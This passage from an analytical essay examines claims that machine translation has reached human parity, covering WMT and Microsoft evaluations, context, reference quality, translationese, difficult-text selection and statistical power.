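The human translation won in all four rows. Läubli and colleagues cite these results to support their own, since the lead grows down the table. But the table is weaker evidence about context than it first appears. The first two rows differ only in who ran the evaluation, and that alone doubled the lead. The second and third rows, both from WMT, come from the same group of raters, and adding context raised the lead by just 0.02. The large jump comes in the last row, where raters had read no more text than in the row above but scored the article as a whole. They did this on a final screen, after scoring each of its sentences in order. Perhaps a reader who has noticed that an article doesn't hang together finds it hard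 to blame any one sentence. The jump doesn't come just from standardisation, because the lead also grew on the raw 100-point scale, from 4.3 points to 7.3.

The human translation also won without context, so a lack of context alone can't explain why it had lost the year before. Barrault and colleagues say they don't know the reason. The 2018 translations may have been worse, the articles were different, and the earlier trial had used only isolated sentences.

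By then the Prague team had started building systems that translate several sentences together. *English-Czech Systems in WMT19* (2019) cites the finding of Läubli and colleagues as one reason. The new systems brought little improvement at first. The best of them tied with the older sentence-by-sentence system when raters scored sentences in context (0.402 against 0.401) and scored slightly lower on whole articles.

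Two specialised tests at the same conference suggest that the importance of context depends heavily on the kind of text. Trained linguists found that, in essays and letters, the English-to-Czech systems handled connecting words and the ordering of information about as well as the human translator. Barrault and colleagues report that even the best systems produced practically useless translations of a legal agreement, where a defined term has to stay the same throughout, though this test used only one agreement. Inconsistent names do more harm in a contract, where two names may mean two different things, than in a news story, where a reader can work out that both refer to one festival.

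### The 2018 result, re-tested in context

Popel and colleagues, who had built the winning system and now called it CUBBITT, tested whether it would still win if raters could see the context. They reused the 2018 articles, along with the machine translations and human reference from that year. Six professional translators, seven non-professionals with excellent English and three translation scholars compared the two versions without knowing which was which. They could read the entire English original and scored up to ten consecutive sentences from each article, rating each sentence from 0 to 10 separately for adequacy, fluency and overall quality. One non-professional failed an attention check, which left 15 raters and 53 articles.

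| Question | Raters | Machine better | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Non-professionals | 52% | 26% |
| Adequacy | Professionals | 49% | 33% |
| Fluency | Non-professionals | 26% | 48% |
| Fluency | Professionals | 23% | 64% |
| Overall quality | Non-professionals | 41% | 38% |
| Overall quality | Professionals | 32% | 56% |

The remaining sentences were ties. All the differences are statistically significant except the non-professionals' verdict on overall quality.

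The machine kept its lead on adequacy even among professionals with access to the context, whereas Läubli and colleagues found the opposite for Chinese to English. Hiding the context had therefore not made WMT's 2018 trial wrong about adequacy, the only quality it asked about. The human translator's advantage was in fluency. Professionals gave fluency more weight than the other raters did when they judged overall quality, so they put the human version clearly ahead where the non-professionals saw no difference. The same machine could be called superhuman, at parity or worse than a human on the same articles, depending on the question and the raters.

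Context did make a difference, however. Six of the raters also marked errors in 405 sentences, and found errors due to cross-sentence context in 11.7% of the machine's sentences and 5.2% of the human translator's. When Popel and colleagues left out the sentences with such errors, the non-professionals clearly preferred the machine on overall quality, by 49% to 29%. With those sentences included, the result was a 41% to 38% tie, so context errors were enough to change these raters' verdict from superhuman to parity.

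The machine's advantage on adequacy came partly from the human translator, who added, omitted and changed meaning more often than CUBBITT did. For the 2019 contest, WMT told its translation agency not to add or remove information, and Popel and colleagues suggest this is one reason the two years' results are hard to compare. They also argue that the 2019 contest can't confirm or refute the machine's lead on adequacy, because it collected only one overall score. That is debatable, since WMT asked its 2019 raters how adequately each translation expressed the meaning of the original. The human translation won on that question, though it was a different translation of different articles.

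The study has other limits. The system's developers ran it, although the raters did not know the source of each translation. It covers only news translated in one direction, and the human translations came from one agency. Popel and colleagues accept that highly qualified translators with unlimited time would probably beat any machine. Their paper also includes a "Translation Turing test", in which 9 of 15 participants could not reliably tell CUBBITT's sentences from human ones. Participants saw isolated sentences, so the test, like the 2018 trial, could not detect errors that are visible only in context.

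### The price of showing more text

Judging whole articles may reveal more errors, but each judgement takes much more reading. The Chinese articles that Läubli and colleagues drew on averaged just over eight sentences, so judging one article takes about as much reading as judging eight separate sentences. With a fixed budget, organisers end up with far fewer data points and may miss real differences. Barrault and colleagues therefore refused to treat the many ties in their whole-article scores as evidence of parity. Their crowd workers were also somewhat less consistent in the two language pairs where they judged whole articles. When the same translation came up twice, 88% to 89% of those who had passed the attention check gave it similar scores, compared with 94% to 99% in the pairs where they judged isolated sentences.

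In 2019, WMT compromised by having raters score every sentence, but in order and within the article. An eight-sentence article then yields eight scores instead of one, and the rater has already seen the first name used for the festival when the Python appears. Barrault and colleagues consider this the right setting for claims about human parity. They think isolated sentences would be a fair test only if the human translator had also worked on isolated sentences, and few people need translations made that way.

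Läubli and colleagues recommend going further and making the whole document the unit of evaluation. The Czech results give some support to both approaches, since scoring sentences in context was enough to show that the human translation was better but produced a smaller lead than scoring whole articles. The choice matters most when two translations are nearly equal, which is also when organisers most need the data points they would lose by scoring whole documents.

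How much surrounding text a rater needs depends on the error. A rater needs only one neighbouring sentence to notice the second festival. They may need all six sentences to notice the app with three names, and perhaps a definition many pages earlier to judge a term in a contract.

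## Which human translation is the machine compared with?

Microsoft's 2018 evaluation included three human-made English versions of the same Chinese text. Combo-6 tied with one of them and beat the other two.

| Version | Origin | Raw score | Standardised score | Verdict on Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo-6 | Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 | |
| New human translation | A vendor's translators, working from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 | Parity |
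| Post-edited translation | A vendor's translators, correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 | 0.141 | Machine better |
| Original WMT reference | Supplied with the test set | 62.1 | −0.115 | Machine better |

If Hassan and colleagues had used only the reference that came with the test set, Combo-6 would have counted as superhuman on the same ratings. They make a similar claim in their abstract, where they describe the system's output as significantly better than crowd-sourced, non-professional translations.

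The new human translation and the original reference differed in score by 0.335, about 20 times the gap between the new translation and Combo-6. The original reference scored closer to Microsoft's ordinary online service (−0.398) than to the new human translation.

Combo-6's win over the post-edited version is less secure than its win over the original reference, which it beat in all six separate campaigns. Combo-6 beat the post-edited version in the pooled scores, but the difference was not significant in four of the six campaigns, and on one sample the post-edited version scored higher (0.247 against 0.147).

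### What was wrong with the original reference?

WMT took half of the test set from English newspapers and had it translated into Chinese, as Toral and colleagues explain. For those sentences, the original English reference is the newspaper's own text rather than a translation. Microsoft's raters compared that text with the Chinese, so any mistake in the Chinese translation counted against the English original.

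One of these articles announces an event with the writers of a book about the Los Angeles Central Library. The Chinese translation calls the library in the book's title a museum. A rater who trusted the Chinese text would have judged the original English inaccurate and Combo-6's "Los Angeles Central Museum" correct. Hassan and colleagues did not report separate scores for the two halves, so it is unclear how much this lowered the reference's score.

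Some of the reference may also have come from a machine. Google Translate's output scored 34 BLEU against it, compared with 24 for Microsoft's online service, although raters scored the Microsoft output slightly higher. Against the new human translation, the two services scored almost the same (18 and 17). One would expect this pattern if some translators had started from Google's output. Hassan and colleagues had seen crowd workers use online translation engines when they were supposed to be translating, and thought that many barely knew one of the two languages. Another possible explanation is that Google's system was trained on the texts.

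Toral and colleagues found problems in the new translation too. Many of the sentences they checked had grammatical errors or mistranslations, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". They suspected an inexperienced translator or poorly corrected machine output. The low BLEU scores make machine output less likely, at least from those two engines, and Microsoft had told the translators not to use machine translation. The examples also come from articles first written in English, so the translator had to work from awkward Chinese. Still, the errors make the machine's tie with this translation a smaller achievement.

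### A second professional translation

For their 2020 follow-up, Läubli and colleagues ordered another professional translation of the articles first written in Chinese. It came from a different vendor, and in the final check a native English speaker edited it heavily for fluency. The team then repeated its earlier experiment, comparing the edited translation with Combo-6 and with the new translation that Microsoft had ordered ("Microsoft's translation" below). The table gives the results for whole articles, including those from the earlier experiment.

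| Question | First version | Second version | First better | Tie | Second better | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Microsoft's translation | Combo-6 | 52% | 11% | 37% | Yes |
| Adequacy | Edited translation | Combo-6 | 50% | 9% | 41% | No |
| Adequacy | Microsoft's translation | Edited translation | 64% | 9% | 27% | Yes |
| Fluency | Microsoft's translation | Combo-6 | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22% | Yes |
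| Fluency | Edited translation | Combo-6 | 61% | 21% | 18% | Yes |
| Fluency | Microsoft's translation | Edited translation | 34% | 22% | 44% | No |

On adequacy, replacing one vendor's human translation with another's changed the verdict from "human better" to parity. But the vote only moved from 104–74 to 100–82, which could easily be due to chance. The direct comparison between the two human translations, in which raters preferred Microsoft's by 128 to 54, is much better evidence that they differed in quality.

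It is also surprising that the two human translations did almost equally well against the machine. If each translation had a single strength that determined how often it won, like a chess rating, their results against Combo-6 would predict that Microsoft's translation beat the other by only about 97 to 85. Perhaps raters notice a missing detail when the other translation is careful, but mind it less when the other translation has wrong words. Different raters may also have had different tastes.

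The adequacy result for single sentences is unclear. Läubli and colleagues report no significant preference between the edited translation and Combo-6, but their percentages (46.6% against 34.6% of 416 judgements) imply about 194 judgements for the edited translation and 144 for Combo-6. Under the sign test they used, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Either the percentages or the reported lack of significance may be a mistake, so the whole-article figures are safer to rely on. If the percentages are right, the human lead was 12 points on sentences and 9 on articles, so showing raters the whole article did not widen it this time.

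Läubli and colleagues conclude that test organisers should not heavily edit human translations for fluency, because this can make them less accurate. The editing is a plausible cause of the lower accuracy, but the vendor changed too, and the team did not test an unedited version of the same translation. Following the advice may also make the human translation less like the work that clients receive, because, as the team acknowledges, agencies normally revise translations with fluency in mind.

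### Counting the errors

The co-author who found the context errors in the blind check of 150 sentences also marked other kinds of error, and checked the edited translation too.

| Sentences with | Microsoft's translation | Edited translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| A wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| A missing grammatical word | 15 | 7 | 22 |
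| A mistake in a name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The edited translation has about as many wrong words as Microsoft's and far fewer than Combo-6's, but it leaves out content in nearly twice as many sentences as Combo-6 does. For example, it omits that meetings between Apple and the retailer Suning were recent. Another sentence reads smoothly but changes the meaning. The Chinese describes three routes by which the sweet potato arrived, while the edited English mentions three theories about how it was introduced. Combo-6's "three main lines" is clumsy but closer to the Chinese.

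The way errors are counted also affects the verdict here. The edited translation and Combo-6 do not differ significantly in how many sentences contain any error (103 and 118). But if each sentence is counted once for every type of error it contains, such as a wrong word or a misspelled name, the totals are 177 and 237, a significant difference. Microsoft's translation has a total of 129 on the second count and is significantly better than both on either count.

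Markers can apply very different standards. This co-author found wrong words in 57% of Combo-6's sentences, while Microsoft had found them in 7.6% in its own analysis. The samples were different, and articles first written in Chinese may be harder to translate, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often Combo-6 makes errors. They are more useful for comparing the three versions, because one person marked all three by the same standard. A second marker would have shown how much the ranking depends on that standard.

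### Why professional translations differ

Hiring translators from one agency does not guarantee consistent quality. For WMT's 2020 contest, three translators from the same agency each translated 130 English news articles into Czech. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023) had 11 people rate translated excerpts from 20 of the articles and found clear differences between the three translators' work. The weakest translation described Professor Blair Grubb, a vice-principal at the University of Dundee, as an official of "Blair Brubb University".

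Läubli and colleagues suggest several reasons why human translations vary in quality. A translator may misread the original or write unnatural prose if one of the languages is not their own. Someone who usually translates product manuals may not know the vocabulary of political news. A translator who has hours to check the work, or a reputation to protect, will usually do better than one in a hurry, and low pay per word encourages translators to rush.

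To see what more time and skill could achieve, Zouhar and colleagues added a fourth version by two experienced translators who also study translation. One of the pair drafted each text and the other criticised it in written comments, until they agreed on every solution and neither could suggest a better one. Raters scored this version highest in every category, and individual raters preferred each agency version to it in only 4% to 6% of segments. One of the two translators also co-wrote the study, but the raters weren't told who had made each translation. The study included no machine translation, but a system that matched the weakest agency version might well have lost to the pair's version.

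The best of the three agency versions came from a translator who had corrected machine output. Likewise, Microsoft's post-edited translation scored higher than the original WMT reference. Hidden use of machine translation therefore doesn't always make a human translation worse. It is a problem for a parity test because the human translation is then partly machine output, and a tie may only mean that two machines are equally good.

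Translators' skill also varies with experience, though not consistently. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with junior, medium and senior translators from one company. A junior might be a graduate student with a year or two of experience, while seniors needed at least ten years and excellent results in the company's tests. Expert raters marked errors in 1,600 sentences, and the researchers weighted each error by how much of the translation it covered.

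| Translator | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 3.27 | 18.19 |
| Medium | 3.30 | 20.19 |
| Senior | 1.83 | 12.04 |
| GPT-4 | 3.71 | 20.43 |

GPT-4 was roughly level with the junior and medium translators but had about twice the senior translators' score for major errors. A report that it had matched "professional translators" would have been fair for two of the three grades. The averages also combine language pairs with different results. Between Chinese and English, the seniors were far ahead of everyone else. Between English and Russian, the seniors' scores were almost identical to GPT-4's, and the juniors made fewer accuracy errors than either. Each task apparently had only one translator per grade, so these results may reflect individuals more than grades.

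Yan and colleagues forbade their translators to use machine translation or GPT models, because they had found that translators now rely on them heavily. The ban makes it clear what the machine is being compared with, but the translators were not working as they normally do. A client choosing between a machine and a translator may care more about how the machine compares with a translator who uses one.

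### A good rival can be a poor answer key

Organisers often compare the machine's output with a human translation and also use that translation as the reference for scoring. A weak human translation makes the machine look better in the comparison, but as a reference it can make the machine look worse, because raters or automatic metrics may penalise a correct translation that differs from it. The second risk applies wherever raters judge against a reference, as they did for German to English at WMT in 2019.

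*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) compares four human translations of varying quality and finds that automatic metrics worked best when the reference was a standard professional translation rather than the best one. Better translators depart more from the structure of the original, so a literal but correct machine translation shares less of their wording. An organiser who chooses a reference because metrics work well with it may therefore end up comparing the machine with a weaker human translation.

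### This translation, a typical professional or the best one?

A claim that a machine is "better than a human translator" can mean three different things, and each needs a different sample of people.

The narrowest claim is that the machine's version is better than one particular translation. Testing this requires only one human translation, if there are enough sentences and ratings. Microsoft's experiment was this kind of test.

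To claim that a machine is better than a typical professional, researchers need several translators, ideally drawn at random from a defined group, such as everyone an agency would assign to news articles at its usual rates. More sentences from one translator cannot replace more translators. If *k* translators each translate the same large set of *n* sentences, the uncertainty in their average score is roughly

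standard error² = (variance between translators / *k*) + (variance between sentences / *n*)

If translators' true averages on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 3 points, an estimate for the whole group based on one translator has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, even with a million sentences. With nine translators, the margin falls to about 2 points. Even among professionals, the choice of translator can change the result. In the 2020 German contest that Freitag and colleagues re-examined, WMT's raters had placed one machine system below one professional translation and above another.

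Researchers must also decide what "typical" means. If a few translators do very badly, a machine can beat the group's average score and still lose to most of its members. Reporting the share of translators the machine beats would reveal this, but it requires enough translations from each translator to judge them individually.

To show that a machine is better than the best professional translator, researchers have to search for the best. They could have a large group translate one set of texts, then test the top performers against the machine on new texts, since whoever comes first in a large group has probably been lucky as well as good. The translators would also need enough time to do their best work, and perhaps a colleague to review it, as the Czech pair had. Even then, a win would show only that the machine beat the best translators the researchers found, while a clear loss to any one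 of them would refute the claim.

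## Does the choice of test texts decide the winner?

Half of Microsoft's test set came from English newspapers and had been translated into Chinese, so Combo-6 and the vendor's translators were translating that half back into English.

WMT built its test sets this way to save money. It runs its contest in both directions, and the same sentence pairs can test both Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese systems. But about half of the input in either direction is then already a translation. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, call such test data "reverse-created" and point out that people rarely need a machine to translate text that someone has already translated from the target language.

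### Why translated text is easier to translate

Translated text tends to differ from original writing in ways researchers call translationese. It is often simpler, more explicit and less ambiguous than the original, keeps to conventional grammar and carries traces of the source language. These traits could help a machine translate it, because a less ambiguous sentence leaves fewer chances to guess wrong, and Chinese that still follows English sentence structure is probably easier to turn into good English.

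To check whether the two halves of the test set differed in this way, Toral and colleagues measured their lexical variety with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Longer texts repeat more words, so the team compared samples of about 22,270 words each. The ratio was 0.193 for text first written in Chinese and 0.171 for text translated from English, a difference of 13%. The sentences first written in Chinese were also about a fifth longer.

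This fits the idea that translated text is simpler, but the two halves also contain different articles. Among the articles the team's raters judged, the English ones averaged 25.5 sentences and the Chinese ones 7.3. A few long articles repeat more words than many short ones, so part of the difference in variety may come from article length rather than translation.

### One set of ratings, two verdicts

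The table splits the TrueSkill scores from the experiment by Toral and colleagues according to the language in which the sentences were first written.

| Sentences | Human translation | Combo-6 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written in Chinese (299) | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 |
| First written in English (204) | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 |
| All (503) | 1.587 | 1.231 | −2.819 |

The human translation was significantly better on sentences first written in Chinese. Combo-6 was ahead on those first written in English, but not significantly, and that result comes from only eight articles. The human translation won even with the English articles included (last row), so the choice of texts can't be the only reason this experiment and Microsoft's had different results. The raters and the amount of context also differed.

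Microsoft's own ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because the same raters judged both kinds of sentence in the same way. Graham and colleagues split the ratings behind the headline result. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Translation | First written in Chinese (92 sentences) | First written in English (89 sentences) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 2.9 |
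| Post-edited Google output | 64.1 | 70.3 | 6.2 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Sogou, winner of WMT's 2017 contest | 56.2 | 68.8 | 12.6 |

The English-origin sentences raised the machines' scores far more than the human translator's, with the post-edited version, part machine and part human, in between. On those sentences, Combo-6 scored significantly higher than the new human translation, so a researcher who tested only English-origin sentences could have called Combo-6 superhuman. On the Chinese-origin sentences, the human translation led by 2.8 points, but the lead was not significant with only 92 sentences.

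Toral and colleagues had already re-analysed the ratings from all of Microsoft's campaigns together. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to account for sentence length and for differences between raters and sentences. On Chinese-origin text, the human translation scored about 5 points higher than Combo-6. This difference fell just short of significance in the model of all the sentences (p = 0.06) but was significant in a model of the Chinese-origin sentences alone. On English-origin text, Combo-6 scored slightly higher, but this time the difference was not significant.

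### The same bonus in other languages

Graham and colleagues then looked at every system in WMT's 2017 and 2018 contests. Almost all of them scored higher on reverse-created text. An earlier version of the study, *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019), gives the average gain for each of 16 language directions. The gains ranged from 1.65 points (Russian to English) to 18.04 points (English to Latvian).

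In both directions, the machines scored higher on text that was already a translation. Systems translating from Chinese into English scored 3.56 points higher on articles first written in English than on articles first written in Chinese. Systems translating from English into Chinese scored 8.43 points lower, on average, on the articles first written in English. Easier stories in the English newspapers can't be the whole explanation, because they would have raised scores on those articles in both directions.

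Part of the gain may come from the references rather than the source text. WMT's raters mostly compared the output with a reference, which for reverse-created sentences is the original newspaper text. But Microsoft's raters worked from the Chinese source, and their ratings show the same pattern.

Nearly every machine got the bonus, so human raters usually ranked the machines similarly on both kinds of text. One exception was Turkish to English in 2018, where the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.703 (1 would be perfect agreement). Rankings by the automatic metric BLEU were less stable, with a correlation of 0.106 in the worst case. In a test of parity with human translators, however, the bonus goes mostly to the machine.

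WMT stopped using reverse-created text in 2019, and Graham and colleagues say that their analysis prompted the decision. They also repeated Microsoft's evaluation using only articles first written in Chinese. Crowd workers rated about 900 sentences per translation, in order within their articles. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 76.5, a significant difference. The result shows that crowd workers can favour the human translation under better conditions. It doesn't show how much the texts alone mattered, because they changed the texts, the context and the number of sentences together.

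### How the mix sets the verdict

A test that mixes easy and hard items gives a weighted average:

overall win rate = (share of easy items × win rate on easy items) + (share of hard items × win rate on hard items)

In an invented example, a machine wins 55% of its comparisons with a human translator on easy items and 40% on hard ones. Even with the same machine, translator and raters, the overall result depends on the mix of items. If half of the items are easy, the machine wins 47.5% overall and the translator comes out ahead. If two thirds are easy, it wins 50%, and if four fifths are easy, it wins 52%.

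The result in Microsoft's headline sample also depends on the mix of English-origin and Chinese-origin sentences. Combo-6 scored 3.8 points higher than the human translation on English-origin sentences and 2.8 points lower on Chinese-origin ones, so they would tie if about 42% of the sentences came from English. The actual share was 49%, which gave the machine its lead of half a point. With a share of 30%, the same scores would have put the human translation ahead by about 0.8 points. The 49% share resulted from WMT's way of saving on translation costs and was not chosen to match what users translate.

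### When the texts are too easy for both sides

Removing reverse-created text does not guarantee that a test is hard enough. If a human and a machine both translate a sentence perfectly, that sentence can't show which is better. Suppose the human translator is 10 points better on difficult texts, but nine out of ten texts in the test are so easy that both get full marks. The average gap is only 1 point, and raters could easily miss it. This is a ceiling effect, and it makes a finding of parity more likely whichever side is better.

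In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) found that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 on WMT's 2024 test set, and that the top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors.

To find harder texts, the team trained a model called Sentinel on raters' scores from earlier WMT contests. Sentinel uses only the source text to predict the score a translation of it would get. The English texts it ranked hardest included the line "City get a nice easy draw at home", which is confusing to anyone who doesn't recognise it as football news. The single word "Washington" was among the easiest.

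The predictions are rough. The team measured them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Sentinel's tau was 0.18, meaning it put roughly six in ten pairs of texts in the right order. Ranking texts by length gave 0.12, and asking the language model GPT-4o gave 0.08. Even a ranking based on each text's actual average score would reach only 0.22, because a text that is hard for one system or target language may be easy for another. Still, choosing the quarter of texts that Sentinel predicted would be hardest lowered the average score from 84.4 to 79.1 and the share of perfect translations from 21% to 12%.

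WMT adopted the method in 2025, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers scored each paragraph with a newer version of Sentinel, averaged the scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. They then read the selected texts and removed any that were garbled. They selected texts this way for news, social media and speech, but had too little material to do so for literary, educational and dialogue texts. All the texts were originally in the source language. For the human evaluation, the organisers kept only the half of the test set on which the translations differed most from one another.

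Scores on the new test set were further from the maximum, and even the best system for a language often scored below 90 on a segment. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to compare the two years, measuring difficulty as the number of points a translation fell short of 100. Difficulty rose from 6.4 to 14.3 for news and from 8.3 to 17.3 for speech, but only from 10.1 to 11.8 for social media. Both selection and length contributed to the increase, since the 2025 passages were much longer and longer passages tend to be harder.

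### Hard for machines, or hard for everyone?

Choosing texts that machines translate badly could bias a comparison in favour of humans. Suppose a human and a machine are equally good, each mistranslating 10 texts out of 100, and their failures are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 10 texts that the machine got wrong, the machine gets none right and the human gets about nine right.

WMT's method is much milder than this. Sentinel has no access to the translations in the contest, and its predictions are often wrong. But it learned from contests in which machines produced most of the translations, so it may have learned more about what is hard for machines than about what is hard for people.

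Proietti and colleagues tested whether texts that are hard for machines are also hard for human translators. On the 2024 texts, they compared the scores of a human translation with those of four machine systems. Kendall's tau was 0.11 to 0.14 between the human translation and a machine, and 0.15 to 0.22 between two machines. Texts that were hard for one machine were therefore somewhat hard for the human translators too, but less reliably than for another machine. All these correlations are low, partly because so many scores were close to 100.

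The 2025 results give another indication. The table shows averages for translation from English into nine languages. The machine is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall that year.

| Kind of text | Selected for difficulty? | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | No | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| News | Yes | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| Social media | Yes | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| Speech | Yes | 77.9 | 82.7 |

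The averages leave out Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. For Maasai, even the human translation scored below 10. Gemini scored 0.9 on Egyptian Arabic news, probably because it wrote in standard Arabic instead of the dialect.

Humans were ahead of the machine only on the literary texts, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. If the selection had strongly favoured humans, they would be expected to do best on the selected texts. Kocmi and colleagues also note that good translations of such difficult material are hard to get, even from professionals. But the selected and literary texts are of different kinds, and the speech texts were automatic transcripts with errors, so the table can't separate the effect of the selection from that of the subject matter. A better test would have professionals and machines translate both the selected news articles and a random sample from the same newspapers.

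Searching more aggressively for difficult texts carries more risk. Xu and colleagues built a program that searches the web for topics that machines translate badly. Out of about 3,000 topics, the hardest was the difference between "prison" and "jail", and two others in the top five were about property law. Human translators might struggle with these too, since legal terms often have no exact equivalent in another legal system, but none took part in the study. Xu and colleagues also warn that people are poor at guessing which topics are hard for a model. For example, a model may handle Baroque music theory well, although it sounds difficult, but can fail on an ordinary topic like concrete masonry.

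The search can also mistakenly find texts that are hard to score rather than hard to translate. When the program used only one automatic metric, difficulty rose from 17.3 to 20.1 on that metric during the search but fell from 6.5 to 5.7 on a second metric. Combining the two metrics reduced the problem.

### What the average stands for

Testing on hard texts makes it easier to see which translator is better at them, but the average score no longer shows how well each translator handles ordinary work. WMT's English news texts in 2025 were opinion pieces, because the organisers expected these to be harder than plain reporting. A machine that translates such articles worse than a human might still match the human on most of what a newspaper prints.

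The number of items can also make a test seem broader than it is. The 85 segments of English literary text in 2025 all came from the first two chapters of one amateur story. The human translators' lead in the table is therefore evidence about that story, but only weak evidence about fiction in general.

Someone who knows what mix of texts a translator will face can reweight the results to match. In the invented example, a client with 30% easy texts should expect the machine to win 44.5% of comparisons, while one with 90% easy texts should expect 53.5%. This works only if the researcher reports results for easy and hard texts separately and both groups resemble the client's own texts. An average over test items supports a claim only about the population of texts they represent.

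## Does "no significant difference" mean equal quality?

Even with suitable raters, texts and translators, researchers have to decide what result counts as parity. Hassan and colleagues counted any result in which a statistical test found no significant difference, but a test can miss a difference because it is too weak to detect it.

### How a weak test produces parity

A significance test can find a difference that doesn't exist (a Type I error) or miss one that does (a Type II error). Researchers usually limit the risk of a Type I error to 5%. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Power rises with the number of ratings and falls when the ratings are noisier.

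Low statistical power usually hurts researchers, who hope to find an effect, but it helps those who hope to show parity under Microsoft's definition. If raters truly prefer the human translation in 55% of the comparisons that aren't ties, a sign test may still find no significant difference, and the machine would then "reach parity". The table gives the chance of this result when ratings are independent.

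| Untied ratings | Chance of finding "parity" |
|---|---|
| 50 | 92% |
| 189 | 75% |
| 400 | 52% |
| 780 | 20% |
| 1,600 | 2% |

With only five ratings, even a unanimous preference for the human translation would not be statistically significant (p = 0.06), so any machine translation system, however bad, would be counted as reaching parity.

Noisy raters have the same effect. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) reports that crowd workers' scores for translations into English at WMT in 2021 had a standard deviation of about 29 points on the 100-point scale. With that much noise, detecting a true gap of 2 points with 80% power takes about 3,400 independent ratings per translation, compared with about 1,600 when the standard deviation is 20 points.

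### What 189 ratings can rule out

When Läubli and colleagues had professional translators judge adequacy on single sentences, 86 of the 189 untied ratings favoured the human translation. That is 45.5%, and the sign test found no significant preference (p = 0.244). A 95% interval gives the range of true preferences that fit the data reasonably well:

45.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.455 × 0.545 / 189) = 45.5% ± 7.1 points

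The interval for the human translation's share of preferences runs from about 38% to 53%. That range includes both a clear preference for the machine translation, 62% to 38%, and a slight preference for the human one. The experiment was too small to tell whether the two are equal.

How many ratings would have been enough? To detect a true 55–45 split with 80% power:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

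The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.05 is the distance from an even split. The experiment had about a quarter of the required sample size. Halving the distance to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the required sample size, to about 3,100.

A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other also don't show that the conditions differ. That requires comparing them directly. With whole articles, 104 of 178 untied ratings (58.4%) favoured the human translation, a statistically significant preference. The shift between the two conditions was 12.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 23 points, assuming independent ratings. This is some evidence that context mattered, but the size of its effect remains very uncertain.

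### How many sentences are enough?

Graham and colleagues pointed out that neither Microsoft nor its first critics had considered statistical power. They calculated it for the rank-sum test, which WMT and Microsoft used. In their calculation, a 53–47 gap means that a translation from the better system scores higher than one from the other system 53% of the time.

| Different items rated | 60–40 | 56–44 | 53–47 | 51–49 |
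|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 44% | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| 385 | over 99% | 82% | 30% | 8% |
| 1,485 | over 99% | over 99% | 81% | 16% |
| 2,970 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 27% |

They aimed for 80% power, a convention from the behavioural sciences, and set a minimum of about 385 different translations. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gap of about 56–44, roughly what they had found between Microsoft's human translation and one of its machine systems, but it would usually miss a gap of 53–47.

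The row for 55 items is a criticism of Läubli and colleagues, whose raters each judged 55 articles. But five of those were attention checks, and the raters worked on two different sets, so the experiment covered 100 articles. Power is still low at that size, about 12% for a 53–47 gap with 110 items. Low power would be a serious problem if the experiment had found parity on whole articles, but it found a significant difference. Low power doesn't explain that result, although small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate the size of the effect.

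When Graham and colleagues repeated Microsoft's evaluation, they also had the crowd workers score whole articles to demonstrate the problem. The human translation averaged 78.9 and Combo-6 averaged 76.0, but with only about 110 articles each, the difference was not significant. The same workers' scores on roughly 900 sentences had shown a significant lead for the human translation. With only the article scores, a researcher could have claimed parity by Microsoft's definition.

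Graham and colleagues also recommend measuring sample size by the number of different sentences rather than the number of ratings. Excluding repeated items used for quality control, Microsoft's headline result is based on 1,629 ratings each for the human and machine translations, but these ratings cover only 181 sentences, 92 of them first written in Chinese. The human translation scored higher on 51 of those 92. According to Graham and colleagues' fuller power table, a test with 92 sentences would detect a true gap of that size only about a quarter of the time.

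In Microsoft's later evaluations on three fresh samples, the human translation led by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. Each of Microsoft's 2018 campaigns had about 600 ratings per translation. Wei and colleagues examined 4,004 comparisons between pairs of translation systems, with about the same number of ratings per system. From Chinese to English, observed gaps above 2.6 points were nearly always significant, but half of the pairs differed by 1.5 points or less. Judging by these results, Microsoft's campaigns were also likely to miss gaps of the size they observed, even if the gaps were real.

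Combining the samples would have made a stronger test. Researchers can do this without putting the samples on one scale by calculating the human lead within each sample and averaging the leads. With the headline sample included, the human translation leads by about 0.9 points on average.

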